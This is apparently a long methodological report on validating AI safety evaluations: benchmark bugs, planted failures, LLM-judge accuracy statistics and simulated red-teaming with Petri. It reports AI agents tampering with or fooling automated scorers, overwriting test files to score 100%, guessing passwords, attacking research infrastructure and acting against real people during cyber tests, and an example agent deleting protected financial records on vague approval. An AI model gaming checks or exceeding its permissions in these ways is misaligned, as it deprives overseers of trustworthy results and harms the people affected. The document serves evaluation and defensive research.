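The do-nothing agent should score zero for completed jobs, but the one in τ-bench scored above zero. A do-nothing agent also commits no violations, so the violation rate alone cannot distinguish a careful agent from a broken one. The developer should always report the completion rate with it. The third agent would expose a scorer that flags every deletion, and the fifth would expose one that checks only the final state of the files.

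Trial runs helped Zhu and colleagues repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Agents passed one type of task so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found a shortcut in the test network. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%. For another type of attack, the scorer checked whether a particular command appeared in a log but not whether it had run, which inflated results by 32.5%. The developer's scorer could make the same mistake if it counted every delete command the agent typed, including those the computer refused.

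Scripted agents catch faults in the set-up, the permissions and the scoring rules. But their sessions are short and tidy, so they miss faults that appear only after hundreds of commands. To find those, the developer can insert obvious violations into a copy of a long, real transcript and send it through the judge, the parser and the final count. The count should rise by exactly the number of violations inserted. The violations need to be obvious so that a miss points to a fault in the software. Subtle ones are useful for a separate test of the judge's accuracy.

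The rarer the fault, the more failures the developer needs to plant to detect it. If the software loses one verdict in ten at random, 30 planted failures have about a 96% chance of exposing the problem. If it loses one in a hundred, the chance drops to 26%, and the developer would need about 300 planted failures to raise it to 95%.

### Repeated runs and reading transcripts

Another easy check is to run the same session twice at fixed settings. The agent's behaviour may vary, but the starting files and standing instructions should be identical, and the scoring program should give the same transcript the same score. A difference in any of these suggests leftover data, a timing problem or an outside service that has changed. Repetition cannot catch a fault that occurs every time. For example, the τ-bench scorer would have given the do-nothing agent 38% on every run.

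Reading transcripts is the check most likely to reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, such as the password guessing that Anthropic's staff noticed. A random sample is a good start, but a sample of 50 transcripts out of 4,000 would miss all 40 sessions with a violation about 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues advise looking at outliers as well. For example, an agent that keeps failing easy tasks may be facing impossible ones, and an agent that succeeds only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut. The developer should also read sessions in which the agent did almost nothing and sessions that the software excluded. Reading transcripts will not reveal events that the log did not record.

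### The setup error in the UK's cyber range

Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses as its hardest test of hacking ability, had a setup error. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the test aims to find out whether models can find and exploit a way through a well-defended network when nobody has planted one. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

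The models started with more access than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones. The models could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login credentials.

AISI disclosed the error and kept the results but reinterpreted them. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute now describes the models as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold inside the network. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

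This seems a sensible way to handle the error. The results still show that two models could take control of a hardened network from a partial foothold, but not that they could have broken in from outside. The comparison between models also remains valid, provided that all three had the same head start.

It is less clear which routine check would have caught the problem. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture, but reviewing a design cannot confirm that every router is configured correctly. A script that tried to reach each internal service from the starting machine might have missed the fault, because the router apparently let through only disguised connections. Reading how the successful runs got past the first barrier would have been more likely to reveal it.

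The other limits that AISI reported are a matter for validation, because AISI knew that they made its simulation differ from a real company's network. It turned off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well on the simulated machines, and it had no security team responding to the attack. AISI also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run had stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. If it had reported only "11 out of 11", readers could not have known that there was an unfinished run that was neither a success nor a failure.

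### When the target can reach the scorer

The faults described so far were accidents, but a capable agent may also interfere with an evaluation deliberately. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its models attacked the company's internal research infrastructure during cybersecurity evaluations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer.

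If a target could have changed the settings or the scores, the developer can no longer trust any result from that period without further checks. The developer needs records that the target could not have changed to establish which runs were sound, and should discard and repeat the rest. Removing only the sessions in which somebody noticed tampering would miss successful tampering, because it would look like an ordinary good result.

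Even a simple attack can ruin a benchmark that is weakly protected. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a test of software engineering, kept its test files in a password-protected archive that the agent could still overwrite. By doing so, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

For the forbidden-action test, the developer could run the judge and the file comparison on a separate machine after each session ends, and send the log to storage that the agent cannot write to. The developer could also compute a checksum (a short code that changes if a file changes) for the grading software and settings before and after the evaluation. A checksum would not show whether the agent had read the grading code. If the agent has read it, it may learn to avoid only the violations that the code detects, and the developer would have to write new scenarios and scoring rules even though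 every file was intact.

Security of this kind belongs in verification because all the other checks assume it. If the target can edit the pipeline after a planted failure has passed through it, that test provides little evidence about later sessions.

### Changes that call for new checks

The evidence for an instrument applies to the version that somebody checked. Revalidation means repeating enough checks after a change to know whether the old evidence still holds.

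Changing only the harness, the software that connects a model to its tasks, can have a large effect on scores. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on this reasoning benchmark with OpenAI's own harness, but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. A developer that switched harnesses between two versions of its agent could see a 37-point change unrelated to the agent.

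A new judge can cause the same confusion. Suppose the old judge flagged 30 sessions of the previous agent, and a new judge flags 42 sessions of the next one. The agent may have got worse, or the new judge may be better at noticing violations. The developer can distinguish these explanations by running both judges on the same stored transcripts, which takes little compute because the agent does not have to repeat any sessions. A developer that rents its judge should do this regularly, because the provider may update the model without changing its name.

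The target also includes the safeguards around the model. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and according to Thesis9, OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. AISI states that its results do not reflect public use. Similarly, if the developer in the running case finishes the evaluation and then adds a confirmation step for deletions, it has changed the target. The change is probably an improvement, but the old failure rate no longer describes the product.

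| What changed | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or version | Run the old and new judges on the same transcripts, and compare the new one with human graders |
| The judge's prompt, rubric or answer format | The same, plus planted failures to test the parser |
| The auditor or the scenarios | Run the scripted agents on the new scenarios and read a sample of sessions |
| The target's model, standing instructions or safeguards | Run new sessions, read a sample, and have people grade some of them |
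| The tools, sandbox, harness or network access | Run all the scripted agents, and run an earlier target in the new set-up |
| The scoring or counting software | Recalculate old results from the stored verdicts |
| Nothing that anyone knows of | Run the scripted agents at regular intervals |

The last row is there because a benchmark can stop working even when its makers have not changed it, as happened with OSWorld. It also serves the same purpose as the monitoring bank supervisors expect. How much of the table a developer needs should depend on model risk.

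Rerunning a previously tested model matters most after a large change to the evaluation set-up. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes such a change. After agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber test, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. AISI had good reason to make these changes, but a model without internet access may fail tasks that it would previously have completed. Unless AISI also runs an older model under the new conditions, nobody can tell how much of the difference between old and new scores comes from the models.

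### Records that let someone repeat the run

For their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded benchmark results with the dataset version and test conditions when available. For attacks on AI systems, they recorded the target, the judge, the attacker's assumed access and the number of attempts allowed. When a study omitted these details, they kept only a narrower claim without the numbers. They also call for "version-locked" evaluation, in which the versions stay fixed.

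A second team that wanted to repeat the forbidden-action test would need:

- the exact version of the agent, with its standing instructions and safeguards
- the scenario files, and a copy of the sandbox with its tools, software versions and network settings
- the versions, prompts and settings of the auditor and the judge, including the rubric
- the limits on turns, attempts and rewinds, and the rules for retrying or excluding a session
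- the number of sessions that the developer started, finished and excluded, with reasons
- every transcript, and every answer from the judge as it stood before parsing
- the results of the verification checks, including any faults that the developer found and left in place.

The developer may have to withhold some of the record from the public, because published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models. It can still give the full record to an outside reviewer.

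Even with the full record, the second team will not get identical transcripts, because language model output is usually partly random, but it should find a similar number of violations. The company that supplied the judge may also have withdrawn the version used in the original evaluation. The team can then regrade the stored transcripts with another judge, which is a good reason to keep them, but it cannot repeat the original evaluation exactly.

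## Checking an AI judge against human judgement

Even if the forbidden-action test passes all of these checks, the judge may grade badly. The developer can find out only by comparing the judge's verdicts with a reference standard, meaning the best answers available. If the question is whether a file is missing, the reference standard is the contents of the disk. If the question is whether an approval was invented, it is usually the verdict of people who know the company's rules and have time to read the whole session.

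The two main figures from the comparison are sensitivity, the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable sessions that it passes. A judge that flags too readily can have high sensitivity but poor specificity, because it also flags many acceptable sessions. If it never flags anything, its specificity is perfect and its sensitivity is zero.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

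The developer should finish the judge's prompt and rubric before drawing the sample, since agreement with people on tuning data is only weak evidence that the judge will match them on new inputs. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, from Google's Chrome for Developers, recommends refining the prompt until the judge's verdicts consistently match people's, then testing the judge on new inputs.

The transcripts should come from the sessions that the judge will grade. If they come from staged sessions, which tend to be short, the developer will learn only how well the judge handles short sessions.

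At least two security engineers should then label each transcript independently, using the judge's rubric but without seeing its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products and films, displayed the judge's verdict on its labelling form and lists this as a limitation because it anchors people towards that verdict. If each transcript takes an engineer twenty minutes, two engineers would need about 333 hours in total to label 500 transcripts.

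If 1.2% of sessions include a forbidden action, a random sample of 500 transcripts will contain only about six failures. To find more, the developer can take extra transcripts from the group the judge flagged, as long as it also samples the unflagged transcripts, which contain the failures the judge missed, and weights each group by its true size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes a method for dividing the labelling effort between the groups to make the final estimate as precise as possible.

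A yes-or-no verdict is easier to validate than a grade. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test called ELITR-Bench, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. A comparison with human scores showed that its grades distinguished only three levels of quality, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. On such a scale, a rise in an agent's average from 7 to 8 may be noise, because both fall in the top level.

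### Agreement when failures are rare

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 sessions and, for the sake of the example, knows the correct label for every transcript:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| No forbidden action | 100 | 9,780 | 9,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 100 of the 120 failures, a sensitivity of 83%, and passes 9,780 of the 9,880 acceptable transcripts, a specificity of 99.0%. Its verdict is correct for 9,880 of the 10,000 transcripts, or 98.8%, but a program that passed every transcript would also be correct for 9,880. Overall agreement cannot be used to tell the two apart, because acceptable transcripts outnumber failures by 82 to one. For the same reason, half of the judge's 200 flags are false alarms despite its high specificity.

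Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flags 2% of transcripts, the correct labels mark 1.2%, and the two agree on 98.8%. If they were unrelated, they would still agree on 96.8%. Kappa is therefore (98.8 − 96.8)/(100 − 96.8), or 0.62 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The program that passes every transcript has a kappa of zero.

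Kappa is an improvement, but it does not distinguish missed failures from false alarms. A judge that caught only 54 of the 120 failures and raised no false alarms would also have a kappa of 0.62. That judge would be much worse for a release decision, so the developer should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Much of the early confidence in AI judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 and the people were choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Neither answer wins nearly all the time, so the agreement rate is little evidence of how well a judge can find one bad session in 83.

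In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models released up to April 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. On the 2023 comparisons, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas probably include them.

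The results on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, are more informative. Kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the 2023 comparisons but near the bottom on JudgeBench. A judge's rank on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about its rank on another, and none of these tasks involved checking an agent's log for broken rules.

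Two studies measured judges' sensitivity, the share of bad outputs they catch, and both found it low. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on feedback about 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a sensitivity of about 20% for a judge of commercial agents that carry out transactions. These figures apply to particular judges and tasks, but they show that the 83% in the example is not a safe default.

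### Recovering the true rate

If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the count. The judge's flags come from two groups, the real failures that it catches and the acceptable sessions that it wrongly flags. If p is the true failure rate, then:

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

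p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the correction lowers the estimate from 2% to (0.02 + 0.9899 − 1)/(0.8333 + 0.9899 − 1), or 1.2%, which is the true rate.

The correction is very sensitive to the specificity when failures are rare:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.8% |
| 99.0% | 1.2% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98.0% | 0% |
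| 97.5% | −0.6% |

At a specificity of 98%, false alarms would account for all 200 flags, so the corrected rate would be zero. An error in sensitivity matters much less here. If the developer assumed 70% instead of 83%, the corrected rate would rise only to 1.4%.

A sample of 500 labels is too small to measure specificity well enough. It would contain about 494 acceptable sessions, and the judge would wrongly flag about five of them. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 97.6% to 99.7%, and the corrected rate anywhere from below zero to about 2%. The engineers would have to label about 9,500 acceptable sessions, nearly all of them, to estimate specificity to within 0.2 percentage points either way.

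This problem has occurred in published corrections. In the study of recommender systems, one specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide which pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model's specificity was 96.8% (91 of 94), so the study reported zero whenever the model marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. Under that rule, if a judge with the same specificity flagged 2% of the developer's sessions, the estimated rate of forbidden actions would be zero.

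The study of AI reviewers handled the uncertainty well. It resampled both the papers and the calibration counts 10,000 times, so its ranges reflect uncertainty about the judge's accuracy as well as about which papers were sampled. A developer who treats a specificity estimated from 94 labels as exact will report a range that is far too narrow.

The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing. In one batch of transactions in *Catching One in Five*, the judge found no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. With no flags, the formula gives zero or less whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The judge is then barely better than guessing, and the formula divides by the sum minus 1, which is close to zero.

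Even precise estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity may not hold for a new agent. Suppose the next version also takes a forbidden action in 1.2% of sessions, but its violations are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of them. In 10,000 sessions, the judge would flag 48 real failures and 100 acceptable sessions. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rate would be about 0.6%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the violation rate had halved. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy by letting the judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs, but the developer would still need labels from the new agent to learn those rates.

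### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average directly, without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades every session, and the engineers label a random sample of them. The developer measures the difference between the judge's average and the engineers' in that sample, then subtracts it from the judge's overall average. In the example, the judge flags 2% of all sessions. If its rate in the sample is 0.8 percentage points higher than the engineers', the estimate is 1.2%.

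The plain form of this method makes the estimate slightly worse in the example. The table gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate, for 500 random labels and 9,500 other sessions that only the judge has graded:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 0.49 percentage points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.51 percentage points |
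| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.38 percentage points |

The plain method doesn't help because the judge makes 120 mistakes (100 false alarms and 20 misses), which is also the number of real failures. Measuring how often the judge is wrong is therefore about as hard as measuring how often the agent fails.

The tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, where 0 leaves the judge out and 1 gives the plain method. The best weight in the example is about 0.47, which makes 500 labels as informative as about 820 without the judge. In practice the gain would be less certain, because the developer would have to choose the weight using a sample with only about six failures.

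The developer could get a more precise estimate by choosing which sessions to label. If the engineers read all 200 flagged sessions and a random 300 of the rest, the standard error would fall to about 0.25 points, because the only remaining uncertainty would be about failures the judge missed. More than half the time, the sample of 300 would contain no missed failures, and the estimate would be 1.0%. The usual formula would then give a standard error of zero, which would be badly misleading, because finding none in 300 is compatible with failures in 1% of the sessions the judge passed.

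### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an AI judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed if it is right no more often than the target model succeeds. This limit applies to even the best method when the labels come from a random sample.

The number of labels saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With the judge, each label can count for at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model it judges, so each label can then count for at most two. In the example, the agent avoids forbidden actions in 98.8% of sessions and the judge is right about 98.8% of them, so the condition just holds. Here ρ² is 0.41, so the judge could make 500 labels count for at most about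 850.

The proof assumes yes-or-no verdicts and a judge that is right at least half the time. It covers only unbiased methods, which give the true rate on average over many repetitions. Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and the 2023 chatbot comparisons. The factor stayed below two, and often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

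This limit matters most for safe targets. If an agent took a forbidden action once in 10,000 sessions, a judge would have to be wrong less than once in 10,000 sessions to avoid the limit. Few human graders could meet that standard, and the theorem applies to them too. Dorner and colleagues make this point about crowdworkers, whose labels would be worth little compared with an expert's if the crowdworkers were less accurate than the target.

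The limit can be higher if grading is much easier than the task. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the target, the maximum factor rises from two to eight. This is plausible for some forbidden actions, since the judge has the rule and the full log and doesn't have to complete a task by a deadline. The developer can test this by counting the judge's mistakes and the agent's failures in the same labelled sample.

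The theorem concerns estimating a rate, but a judge may be much more useful for finding examples. In the running case, engineers would find 100 violations by reading the 200 flagged sessions, compared with two or three by reading 200 random sessions.

One fallback when the evidence is weak is to use the judge only to compare versions of an agent, but this is also less safe than it seems. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge's estimate of a failure rate can be too high or too low by as much as the judge's own error rate, and that this bias can differ between the agents being judged. With 98.8% agreement for both agents, the developer can rely on the judge's ranking only if their true failure rates differ by more than 2.4 percentage points. Failure rates of 1.2% and 0.6% differ by only 0.6 points. The judge may well rank two such agents correctly, but the agreement rate alone doesn't guarantee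 it.

### Biases in current judges

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing AI judges. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that the company warned that judges can favour longer answers, change their verdicts when the options change places, and give too much weight to grammar and formatting. Google recommends checking whether a judge scores the same output consistently, comparing its decisions with those of experts using measures that correct for chance, and using more than one judge. It also warns that a lenient judge can appear accurate when most of the test items are valid.

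The effect of answer order varies widely between models. Norman and colleagues presented each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Yet Qwen was the most consistent judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. It would have scored very well on a test that only repeated the same prompt, because it made the same mistake each time.

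Harder material can make order effects worse. When Norman and colleagues moved from the 2023 comparisons to JudgeBench, the share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently.

Findings conflict on whether answer length affects an AI judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict, at most 0.01 for any judge. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges and found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The results probably differ because Soumik used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, while Norman and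 colleagues looked at answers that differed in many ways besides length. Soumik's controlled pairs seem the better test of whether length itself affects a judge.

Style had the largest effect in Soumik's tests, ranging from 0.10 to 0.76, while order effects were at most 0.04 on the same scale. Judges mostly favoured text with headings and other formatting over plain prose. Changes to the judging procedure helped some models. The most effective change raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 points.

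Most of these studies compared pairs of answers, whereas the developer's judge reads one transcript at a time. Order effects therefore matter less to the developer, but style could matter a great deal, because an agent usually ends a job by reporting what it did. To test this, the developer could take labelled transcripts and rewrite only that report, making it longer, more apologetic or better formatted. The judge's verdicts should stay the same because the agent's commands would not have changed. If sensitivity fell from 83% to 60% when the agent apologised, the apology would be influencing the verdicts.

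*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool from the research organisation RAND. It lists known problems with AI judges, including sensitivity to prompt wording and a preference for their own outputs. It also cites recent studies in which a simple grader with a rubric matched or outperformed more complex methods. A developer should therefore want evidence that a more complex judge is better before using one.

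A correct verdict can also rest on unreliable reasoning. *The Stability Trap* (2026) examined judges that check whether a system followed its instructions. Their verdicts could stay the same across runs while their stated reasons changed. For tasks such as counting words, the reasons were consistent only about 19% of the time, compared with more than 90% when the judge had to pick out specific items. *The Stability Trap* recommends using code to check anything that code can verify. In the running case, a program should check whether the agent deleted a file, and the judge should decide whether an email from a manager amounts to written approval.

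### Errors that the judge and the target share

Google warns that judges may give higher scores to their own outputs and those of related models. In a safety evaluation, a shared misunderstanding is more worrying than this preference. For example, if the agent treats "do whatever you need to" as written approval to delete financial records, a judge built on the same model may read the phrase the same way and pass the session.

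Shared errors matter more as the developer improves the agent. If the judge flags 100 of the 120 violations and the developer trains the next version until it no longer commits violations of those kinds, the 20 that the judge could not detect remain. The judge has not changed, but its sensitivity to the new agent's violations is now zero. It still raises about 100 false alarms, and the Rogan–Gladen correction attributes all of them to imperfect specificity, so the corrected failure rate is zero even though the true rate is 0.2%.

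A judge can also penalise a model for being better than itself. Dorner and colleagues considered a judge that grades other models by whether their answers match its own. They assumed that each of those models correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model ranks last. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of a set of exam questions correctly, but using its answers to grade ten leading models strongly distorted their ranking.

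Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each missed 17% of violations independently, all three would miss a given violation about once in 200 times. If they mostly missed the same violations, all three would miss nearly 17%. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Correlation alone can be hard to interpret, because two accurate judges will also agree. With human labels, the developer can check whether the judges fail on the same transcripts.

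AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* compares several ways of combining the 14 judges of programming feedback. The worst error was 17.6% for individual judges and 14.8% with a majority vote. The judges were far too lenient, so rejecting an output whenever at least four of them called it invalid reduced the worst error to 2.8%. A statistical correction based on human labels did best, at 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of human work.

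The developer should not copy the four-judge rule without testing it. When failures are rare, a rule that makes it easier to flag a session can produce many false alarms. For example, if any one of three judges could flag a session, and each wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable ones, there could be nearly 300 false alarms alongside 120 real violations.

### When the human labels are wrong

A defender of AI judges can reply that people are unreliable graders too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that agreement between human raters is often below accepted thresholds, and that existing benchmarks contain no data on whether a rater would give the same answer twice.

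Human errors also distort the results more when failures are rare. Suppose an engineer catches every real violation but wrongly marks 1% of acceptable sessions as violations. In the example, this adds 99 false violations to the 120 real ones, which raises the measured failure rate from 1.2% to 2.2%. The judge correctly passes nearly all of the 99, so its sensitivity appears to be about 46% when it is really 83%. The developer might then discard a fairly good judge because of the engineer's errors.

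A panel can remove many such errors. If three engineers each made mistakes at that rate and decided by majority vote, only about three false violations would remain, provided their mistakes were independent. They would not be independent if the rule was unclear. Metwally and McDuff (2025) found in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* that more precise rubrics increased agreement between raters. For the forbidden-action test, the developer could specify that written approval must name the folder and come from someone in the finance department.

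Some disagreement will remain because some cases have more than one reasonable reading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examined 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. When raters had to choose a single label, the standard validation method could select a judge that performed up to 30% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed several labels. The developer could likewise let engineers mark a session as "either verdict is reasonable" and report the failure rate with and without those sessions. If the two figures would lead to different release decisions, labelling more transcripts won't settle the question until the operator clarifies the rule.

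Using a model to supply the missing labels does not solve the problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper calls this "a real weakness", since most of its agreement figures compare one model with another, and all the models came from the same family.

The judge is sometimes the better grader, especially of very long sessions, so the developer should ask the engineers to look again when they disagree with it. But if they reconsider only the disagreements, every change they make will move a label towards the judge's verdict, and any mistake they share with the judge will stay hidden. They should also re-read some sessions on which everyone agreed, without knowing which ones those are.

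To show that a judge is better than the engineers, the developer needs a reference standard that depends on neither. For some violations, it can create one by inserting subtle forbidden actions into copies of real transcripts and mixing them with unaltered transcripts that a program has confirmed to be free of that kind of action. The judge and the engineers would then grade the same set. If the judge caught 45 of 50 planted violations and the engineers caught 35, with similar numbers of false alarms, the developer would have good reason to prefer the judge's verdicts on violations of that kind. The result would be weaker evidence about violations that nobody thought to plant.

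## Simulated attackers, users and surroundings

A judge can grade only what happens in a session. If a simulated manager never gives the agent a reason to delete financial records, the agent will probably leave them alone, and even a perfect judge will pass the transcript. The developer therefore also has to check the models that play the attacker, the user and the computer.

### Inside a Petri run

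Petri's auditor plays the manager and invents tool results. It can also create new tools for the target and decide when the session ends. Anthropic's original version also let the auditor write the opening words of the target's reply. Meridian Labs now turns this off by default because many leading models no longer allow it.

In one possible run of the file-server scenario, the auditor writes standing instructions that include the rule about financial records, and gives the agent tools to list and delete files. As the manager, it writes that the server is full and payroll runs at six o'clock. The agent lists the folders, and the auditor makes up their contents: 2 gigabytes of temporary files and 400 gigabytes of old financial records. The agent deletes the temporary files and asks for approval to delete the rest. The manager replies that the finance director is on a flight and would obviously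 agree, and the agent refuses. The auditor then rolls the conversation back to before that reply and instead forwards an email in which the director writes "do whatever you need to". This time the agent deletes the records, and the auditor ends the session.

This outcome depended on small details that the auditor invented. If the auditor had made up 400 gigabytes of temporary files, the agent could have finished the job without touching the records. The rollback also leaves two conversations, and the developer has to decide which to count. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) evaluated only the final branch of each audit, because that is usually where the auditor has tried hardest. Under that rule, this run counts as a failure, although the agent refused the first time.

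The people who write the scenarios also influence the result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises them to test their drafts on a few models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily, and to revise the drafts after reading the transcripts. Scenarios developed this way will tend to provoke failures more often than ordinary office work does.

### Finding failures and producing a score

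Developers use simulated red-teaming both to find failures for people to inspect and to produce a score. Finding failures requires much less proof, because people can learn something from a case without knowing the auditor's accuracy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in Petri's first trials some models tried to report "misconduct" that was plainly harmless, such as discharging clean water. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) uses experimental scenarios to document leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

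If the auditor gets the agent to delete the records, an engineer can check the transcript to confirm that the agent had received the rule, then run the session again. If the agent deletes the records in three of ten repeats, the failure is real, however the auditor found it. The auditor may have invented an absurd situation, so the engineer still has to decide whether it could arise in a real company, but can usually tell by reading the transcript.

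A low failure score may mean that the agent is careful, but it may also mean that the auditor gave up too easily, the invented files looked fake, or the judge was lenient. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the strength of a result as evidence depends on how much the procedure's outcomes differ between safe and unsafe targets, not on how often its attacks succeed.

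Searching effectively for failures can distort estimates of how common they are. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes an automated red-teaming system that first covers every category of risk, then spends more of its budget on the categories where the target has failed. For every target with a baseline for comparison, it found more failures than a fixed set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues warn that its failure rates do not estimate how often failures happen in deployment, because the system deliberately concentrates on weaknesses. If the agent in the running case broke rules only when managers forwarded vague emails, such a search would soon consist mostly of vague emails.

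Meridian Labs makes a similar distinction in its own software. It directs researchers who want to measure a single behaviour reproducibly to Petri Bloom, a companion tool that generates a set of tests for that behaviour.

### Checking a score without labels

The best check on a score is to compare it with human labels or real outcomes, but sometimes neither exists. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between language models without a labelled Norwegian safety benchmark. The paper's open-source tool, SimpleAudit, puts each model through the same scenarios with the same auditor and judge. The judge rates each transcript from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, and the software converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

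Gautam and colleagues propose that such a score should respond to a known difference in safety, depend more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and be stable across repeated evaluations. They tested SimpleAudit against these three requirements with Qwen3.5 models of several sizes and eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law, running each combination ten times.

For the known difference, they compared each ordinary model with an "abliterated" copy, edited to remove its tendency to refuse while leaving its abilities largely intact. They measured the separation with AUROC, the chance that a random run of the safe model scores higher than a random run of the unsafe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every safe run scores higher than every unsafe one. Ten runs of each model make 100 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.89 means the safe model scored higher in about 89 of them.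 Across three target sizes and the four combinations of the more capable local judges and auditors, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. With so few runs, the lowest value is uncertain (95% interval 0.71 to 1.00).

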